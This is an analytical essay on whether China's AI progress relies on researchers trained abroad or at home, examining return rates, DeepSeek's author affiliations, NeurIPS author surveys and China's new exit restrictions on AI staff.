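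A striking number of the 100 stayed, given that the period between the two counts included most of the China Initiative, the pandemic travel bans and the worst of the visa delays. Suspicion evidently made life unpleasant for many of them but did not drive most of them out. Their record is close to the historical one for Chinese researchers who came to America for a PhD, about 90 percent of whom remained long term.

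But the cohort can't show what newer graduates are doing. Everyone in it was already publishing at a leading conference and affiliated with an American institution by 2019, when China had far fewer frontier jobs. It excludes anyone who had returned to China before then, students who arrived in America later, and students who never left China. It also excludes most of the people affected by the visa policies of 2025 and 2026.

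Some of these younger people appear in The Economist's comparison of NeurIPS authors in 2019 and 2025. Among Chinese authors who had earned graduate degrees abroad, the share back in China rose from 12 percent to 28 percent. For 2025, the newspaper followed the Paulson Institute's method and traced almost 4,000 authors from 600 randomly chosen papers. Unlike Sheehan and Zhuang's 100, its sample could include someone who finished a doctorate abroad in 2023 and took a job in China the next month.

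Some of the increase from 12 to 28 percent may come from changes in who publishes. Chinese universities often require papers at top conferences for promotion, while American companies have become more secretive. A graduate who joins a Chinese university is therefore more likely to publish at NeurIPS than a classmate who joins OpenAI. This would raise the measured rate of return even if graduates were no more likely to return than before. It seems unlikely to explain all of such a large increase, though nobody has measured its contribution.

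### The count of returning scientists

Outside AI, the number of scientists returning to China rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022, according to the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* (2026). Nearly 10,000 returned over the whole period, more than half of them from the United States. The figures are from a working paper by Shihang Ru, Heiwai Tang, Bernard Yeung and Xinbei Zhou, who used more than 600,000 papers in highly selective chemistry, physics and life science journals and several general science journals. The data largely omit AI researchers, who publish mainly at conferences.

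Ru and colleagues identified likely Chinese scientists by their names and counted someone as a returnee when the address on their papers changed from an overseas institution to a Chinese one. This method misses a scientist who went home in 2005 and never again published in an elite journal. Such cases became less common as Chinese laboratories improved, so part of the growth may come from returnees becoming easier to detect. The share of papers in these journals with an author based in China rose from about 4 percent in 2003 to 27 percent in 2022.

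This 45-fold increase in the number of people returning each year is compatible with Sheehan and Zhuang's finding that only ten in a fixed group of 100 left for Chinese institutions. The number of returnees can rise sharply while most scientists stay abroad, provided that enough new ones keep leaving China. The Stanford brief also reports that more than nine in ten Chinese citizens who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the United States five years later, compared with roughly 83 percent of more recent graduates as of 2023. The share leaving has thus risen from under 10 percent to about 17 percent, a large change but far smaller than the increase in the number of returnees.

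Between 2003 and 2022, Chinese scientists based in the United States who ranked in the top half by citations became about 3 percentage points more likely to return, relative to those in the bottom half. Chemistry accounted for almost all of that shift. Chemists who returned then outperformed similar colleagues who had stayed in the United States, while life scientists who returned fell behind theirs. Because the results vary so much among laboratory sciences, they are a poor guide to AI, where a returnee may need thousands of chips rather than a laboratory.

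More recent evidence is mostly about students' plans rather than actual moves. In a 2025 LinkedIn survey of more than 1,000 Chinese students taking PhDs abroad, 59 percent intended to return to China after graduating, up from 38 percent a year earlier, according to Financial Radars' *China's top tech minds are increasingly heading home*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal report. The survey wasn't limited to AI, and students often change their minds when they get job offers. But a rise of 21 points in one year is substantial, and if even half of the students who plan to return do so, the next cohort will return at a much higher rate than the researchers of 2019.

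## DeepSeek and the researchers who never left China, 2023 to 2026

Liang Wenfeng founded the AI company DeepSeek in 2023 with money from his hedge fund, High-Flyer, and staffed it largely with young graduates of Chinese universities. That year he told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that a company with short-term goals is right to hire experienced people (Fortune, 2025). He thought basic ability, creativity and passion matter more in the long run, according to a company profile by the research firm Exovera (2025).

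In a July 2024 interview, translated in the newsletter ChinaTalk's *Deepseek*, the interviewer remarked that many Chinese AI companies were obsessed with recruiting from overseas. Liang replied that the team behind V2, a model DeepSeek had released that May, "doesn’t include anyone returning to China from overseas." He said most of the staff were new graduates of top universities, doctoral students in their fourth or fifth year, or people a few years out of school. He accepted that the 50 best people in the field might be working elsewhere, but thought DeepSeek could perhaps train people of that caliber itself. In the translation in Times Higher Education's *DeepSeek harnesses links with Chinese universities in talent war*, he also calls the V2 team "all local." His claim covered only that team, and he made it before the company was famous.

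Later reporting supports him on age and experience. DeepSeek almost never hired experienced people before 2025, according to LabIndex's *DeepSeek Before V4* (2026), an unsigned summary of an article about the company. Of 172 researchers who worked on three generations of its models, more than 70 percent were under 30, and more than 70 percent had no doctorate.

V2 is also evidence of what such a team could do. Its new design, multi-head latent attention, cut one of the main uses of memory in running a language model to between 5 and 13 percent of the usual amount. Liang said the idea came from a young researcher who had been studying how attention mechanisms had evolved, and that a team then spent months getting it to work.

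Few people in Washington paid attention to DeepSeek's hiring until January 2025, when the company released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI, lost 17 percent of its market value, or $600 billion. American policy had concentrated on denying China advanced chips, and R1's performance suggested that skilled people could make up for some of the shortage. If DeepSeek's researchers had trained in California, the United States could try harder to keep others like them, but visa policy would have made little difference if they had trained in Beijing and Hangzhou.

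### Two counts of DeepSeek's authors

Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, tried to find out which it was. Amy Zegart is a senior fellow at the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, and Emerson Johnston was a Stanford master's student. They looked up the 223 researchers named on DeepSeek's first five papers in OpenAlex, a free catalog of research publications, and reconstructed each person's career from the institutions listed on that person's publications. In June 2026 the Hoover Institution published their update, which added the papers on two later models, V3.2 and V4.

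| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55.2%) | 145 (53.5%) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24.4%) | 80 (29.5%) |
| Foreign affiliations, but none in the US | 41 (20.4%) | 46 (17.0%) |

The last row is calculated by subtraction. The share of domestically trained researchers, those whose entire recorded career has been at institutions in China, barely changed, while the share with American experience rose by about five percentage points. The 2026 count had 70 more authors with known affiliations than the 2025 count, including 34 more domestically trained researchers and 31 more with American experience. DeepSeek therefore doesn't seem to have moved away from people with foreign experience as it grew.

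Most of the stays in the US were short. Of the 49 people with US affiliations in the first study, 31 had spent one year there, and only nine had spent five years or more.

Foreign experience was more common among the 31 people who appear on every paper, whom Zegart and Johnston call the Key Team. Only ten of them were in the domestically trained group in 2026, compared with more than half of all authors with known affiliations. The 80 authors with US affiliations were the most cited group, averaging 4,108 citations each.

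These findings are hard to reconcile with Liang's description of the V2 team. Everyone on the Key Team worked on V2, and in the 2025 data 14 of them had spent part of their careers outside China. Liang may have been thinking only of people who had taken degrees or jobs abroad, which would leave out a doctoral student who spent a year visiting an American laboratory. Some of the foreign experience recorded in the Hoover data also probably never happened.

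### Namesakes, gaps and citations

OpenAlex relies heavily on software to match papers to authors, and many different Chinese names are spelled the same way in the Latin alphabet. If the software merges two people called B. Zhang, one person's record will include the other's employers.

There are strong signs that this happened. The US institutions in the 2025 study include Boston Children's Hospital, the MD Anderson Cancer Center, Pfizer, a fuel cell manufacturer and ORCID, which issues identification numbers to researchers. Zegart and Johnston show Liang moving back and forth between China and the United States, but Exovera lists both of his degrees as coming from Zhejiang University, and the introduction to the 2024 interview contrasts him with fund managers who had worked overseas. Zegart and Johnston also list Wang Bingxuan, a core author of DeepSeek's first language model, as having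 moved to the United States and stayed, but LabIndex reports that Tencent hired him away in late 2025.

Merging profiles can add a foreign employer to an author's record but can't remove one, so this error makes the domestically trained share too low and the American share too high. It also inflates the citation counts of the US-linked group, because a profile that merges a DeepSeek engineer with a doctor at an American hospital includes the doctor's papers. In 2025 the US-linked authors averaged about 101 publications each, which is a lot for a company staffed mainly by people in their twenties.

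Other errors instead overcount domestically trained researchers. An address on a paper is only a stand-in for training, so someone who took a master's degree in Pittsburgh without publishing there would look domestically trained, as would someone whose foreign papers ended up in a separate profile.

The number of missing authors rose from 22 of 223 in the first study to 85 of 356 in the update. If all 85 had spent their careers in China, the domestically trained share would be 65 percent, and if none had, it would be 41 percent. The higher end is more likely, because the ten authors who had a profile but no known institution in 2025 averaged 4.4 publications, which suggests that they were junior and had had less time to work abroad.

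Citations are a poor measure of skill here, even when the profiles are accurate. Every author of a DeepSeek paper gets credit for all of its citations, and the median author's count rose from 249 to 681 in a year, partly because other researchers cited DeepSeek's 2025 papers heavily. Of the 197 people listed on the V3 paper, 47 weren't researchers and worked only in data annotation or in business and compliance.

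Zegart and Johnston used citations to argue against the idea that DeepSeek's people were inexperienced, comparing them with the 265 authors of OpenAI's report on o1. But DeepSeek's median author had fewer citations than OpenAI's, 249 against 338. The Key Team did better, with a median of 501, but comparing one company's most regular authors with everyone on the other company's list favors DeepSeek. (The update gives the Key Team's earlier median as roughly 700, so the 2025 figure may itself be unreliable.)

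Together, the errors do not overturn the main result that around half of DeepSeek's authors, and probably somewhat more, had no research career outside China. There is much weaker evidence that those with American experience were the company's best researchers.

### From one company to the field

DeepSeek could be unusual, since Liang set out to hire locally, but a survey of authors at the 2025 NeurIPS conference covers the whole field. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), Damien Ma and Binyi Yang found that 41 percent worked in China and 34 percent in the United States, compared with 27 and 46 percent in 2022. Peking University replaced Google as the top institution.

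China's share could have risen because more of the world's top researchers went to college in China, or because more of those who did now work there. Ma and Yang found that researchers with a first degree from China rose from 46 to 57 percent of the authors. China's retention rate, the share of those researchers who now work in China, rose from 57 to 69 percent. Multiplying the two shares gives the percentage of all authors who both went to college in China and work there. Sheehan and Zhuang report the 2019 figures from the original Paulson Institute study, so the same calculation can be done for three conferences.

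| NeurIPS | First degree from China | Retention rate | Product | All authors working in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 37% | 11% | 11% |
| 2022 | 46% | 57% | 26% | 27% |
| 2025 | 57% | 69% | 39% | 41% |

China's share rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2025. About 7 points came from the larger number of Chinese graduates and about 6 from higher retention. People with first degrees from other countries, including any foreigners whom China recruited, added only about one point.

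The retention rate counts both researchers who never left China and those who earned a doctorate abroad, at Stanford for example, and came home, with or without a talent program's help. Ma and Yang conclude that more Chinese researchers are "staying put," which may well be right, but the rate alone can't distinguish those who stayed from those who returned. The rate can also rise without anyone moving, because some Chinese researchers at American companies drop out of the sample as those companies become more secretive.

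The sampling also changed. Ma and Yang used AI tools to trace more than 10,000 of the 25,677 authors at the 2025 conference, while the 2022 study used a much smaller random sample. The Economist's separate count of the same conference found that half of the researchers had begun their careers in China, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. If the true share of first degrees were 50 percent rather than 57, the product for 2025 would be about 35 percent, and China's lead over the United States could disappear. Sheehan and Zhuang also give different figures for 2022, with 42 percent for the United States and 28 percent for China. But The Economist also found that in 2025, for the first time, more of the conference's papers had lead authors in China than in the United States, and differences of this size are far too small to explain China's rise since 2019.

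The survey is also the source of the 30 to 1 ratio of researchers in the United States with Chinese first degrees to researchers in China with American ones. Ma and Yang call this ratio the "balance of talent flows," but it leaves out returnees with first degrees from China.

Suppose there are 300 such Chinese researchers in America and ten such Americans in China. If 60 of the 300 go home, the ratio falls from 30:1 to 24:1, and those 60 are no longer counted on either side. The actual ratio fell from 46:1 in 2022 to 30:1 in 2025, which could reflect returns, fewer new arrivals in America, or more people with American degrees working in China.

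### Whether China still needs foreign training

The case for self-sufficiency is now fairly strong. China produces more top AI researchers than any other country and keeps most of them. At at least one leading Chinese company, about half of the authors have no recorded experience abroad.

But some of DeepSeek's domestically trained researchers may have learned from professors whom Young Thousand Talents brought back to China. About a quarter of the DeepSeek authors in the 2025 study had ties to the Chinese Academy of Sciences or its affiliates, and others had spent time at Peking University and Tsinghua. The talent programs were meant to staff institutions like these. The Hoover data don't identify anyone's teachers, so the size of this contribution is unknown. It could be considerable, given that the young recruits' colleagues published more after the recruits arrived.

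American lawmakers have offered a rival explanation for China's progress. In November 2026 the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) found that much of it rests on capabilities extracted from American models. A company can extract capabilities by sending a stronger model many questions and training its own model on the answers.

Extraction could account for some of what a Chinese model can do, however good its makers are. It is a poor explanation for V2's attention design, because a model's answers don't show developers how to build a better one. Developers also still have to run the training cluster and decide which experiments to try. Extraction and the developers' skill can both contribute to a model's performance, but the more that performance depends on American outputs, the less evidence it provides about Chinese universities.

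### What the researchers conclude for US policy

Zegart and Johnston take DeepSeek as a warning that controlling chips isn't enough. Their *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* (2025) argues that the United States should compete much harder for foreign researchers and improve science and mathematics teaching in its schools. In a 2025 discussion at the Hoover Institution, Zegart and the China scholar Elizabeth Economy said that China was copying America's old method of investing in long-term basic science while Washington cut research spending. The 2026 update identifies two problems, "retention," meaning that American institutions train people who leave, and "independence," meaning that China now trains leading researchers who never come to the United States.

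The evidence for independence is stronger than the evidence for retention. The update reports that 70.3 percent of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors ended up in China, and that people who had spent longer in the United States were no more likely to stay there. But almost anyone who writes papers for a Chinese company will be in China, and a Tsinghua graduate who took a doctorate at Stanford and then joined Google would not appear in the sample. DeepSeek's author lists can therefore show that some American-trained researchers returned to China, but not what share did.

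Measuring retention means starting with people in America and seeing where they go. Sheehan and Zhuang did this and found that 87 of their 100 researchers stayed. They conclude that the United States is good at keeping established researchers and that the danger is attracting fewer new ones. They recommend an "all of the above" strategy of improving high schools, funding research grants, making visas more predictable, and making the country a place where researchers from China want to live. Their advice overlaps heavily with Zegart and Johnston's, although the two pairs disagree about how much talent America is losing.

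Ma and Yang focus more on explaining where researchers go than on recommending policy. They think the United States still strongly attracts researchers, particularly Chinese researchers, who make up a larger share of its top AI workforce than in 2022. They think more Chinese graduates stay in China because its AI industry has more jobs and American visas have become harder to get.

Washington controls only the visas. They matter a great deal because the United States relies heavily on researchers from abroad. Only 13 percent of the 2025 authors had American first degrees, and 89 percent of those worked in the United States, so they made up about a third of the authors there. Better schools could eventually raise that share, but a pupil who starts high school in 2027 is unlikely to finish a doctorate before the late 2030s.

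### Limits on leaving

Since early 2026, Beijing has restricted foreign travel by leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg. On September 28, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed sources, that spouses, children and other close relatives of some executives at important AI and chip companies now also need permission for even a short trip abroad. Officials grew more worried about losing people and technology after the American company Meta bought Manus, a Chinese AI startup, for $2 billion. Beijing eventually ordered Meta to undo the deal.

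New rules that took effect on September 15 also let China impose exit bans on citizens who endanger the country's "industrial or technological security" or violate its controls on importing and exporting technology, according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026). People who break the law abroad can lose the right to leave for six months to three years after they return. Chong Ja Ian, a political scientist at the National University of Singapore, said the terms are vague and that outsiders will learn how broadly China applies them only from actual cases.

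The limits should keep some senior people in China, but they also give researchers a reason to avoid becoming senior there. Bloomberg suggested that specialists with global ambitions may have to choose early in their careers whether to stay or leave. A Chinese doctoral student in California faces a similar choice, because taking an important job at DeepSeek could now mean asking permission to visit friends in America. The 69 percent retention rate comes from a December 2025 conference, before the reported restrictions began, so it reflects people who were mostly free to leave. Later rates will be harder to interpret, since they will also count people who stayed because they could not leave.
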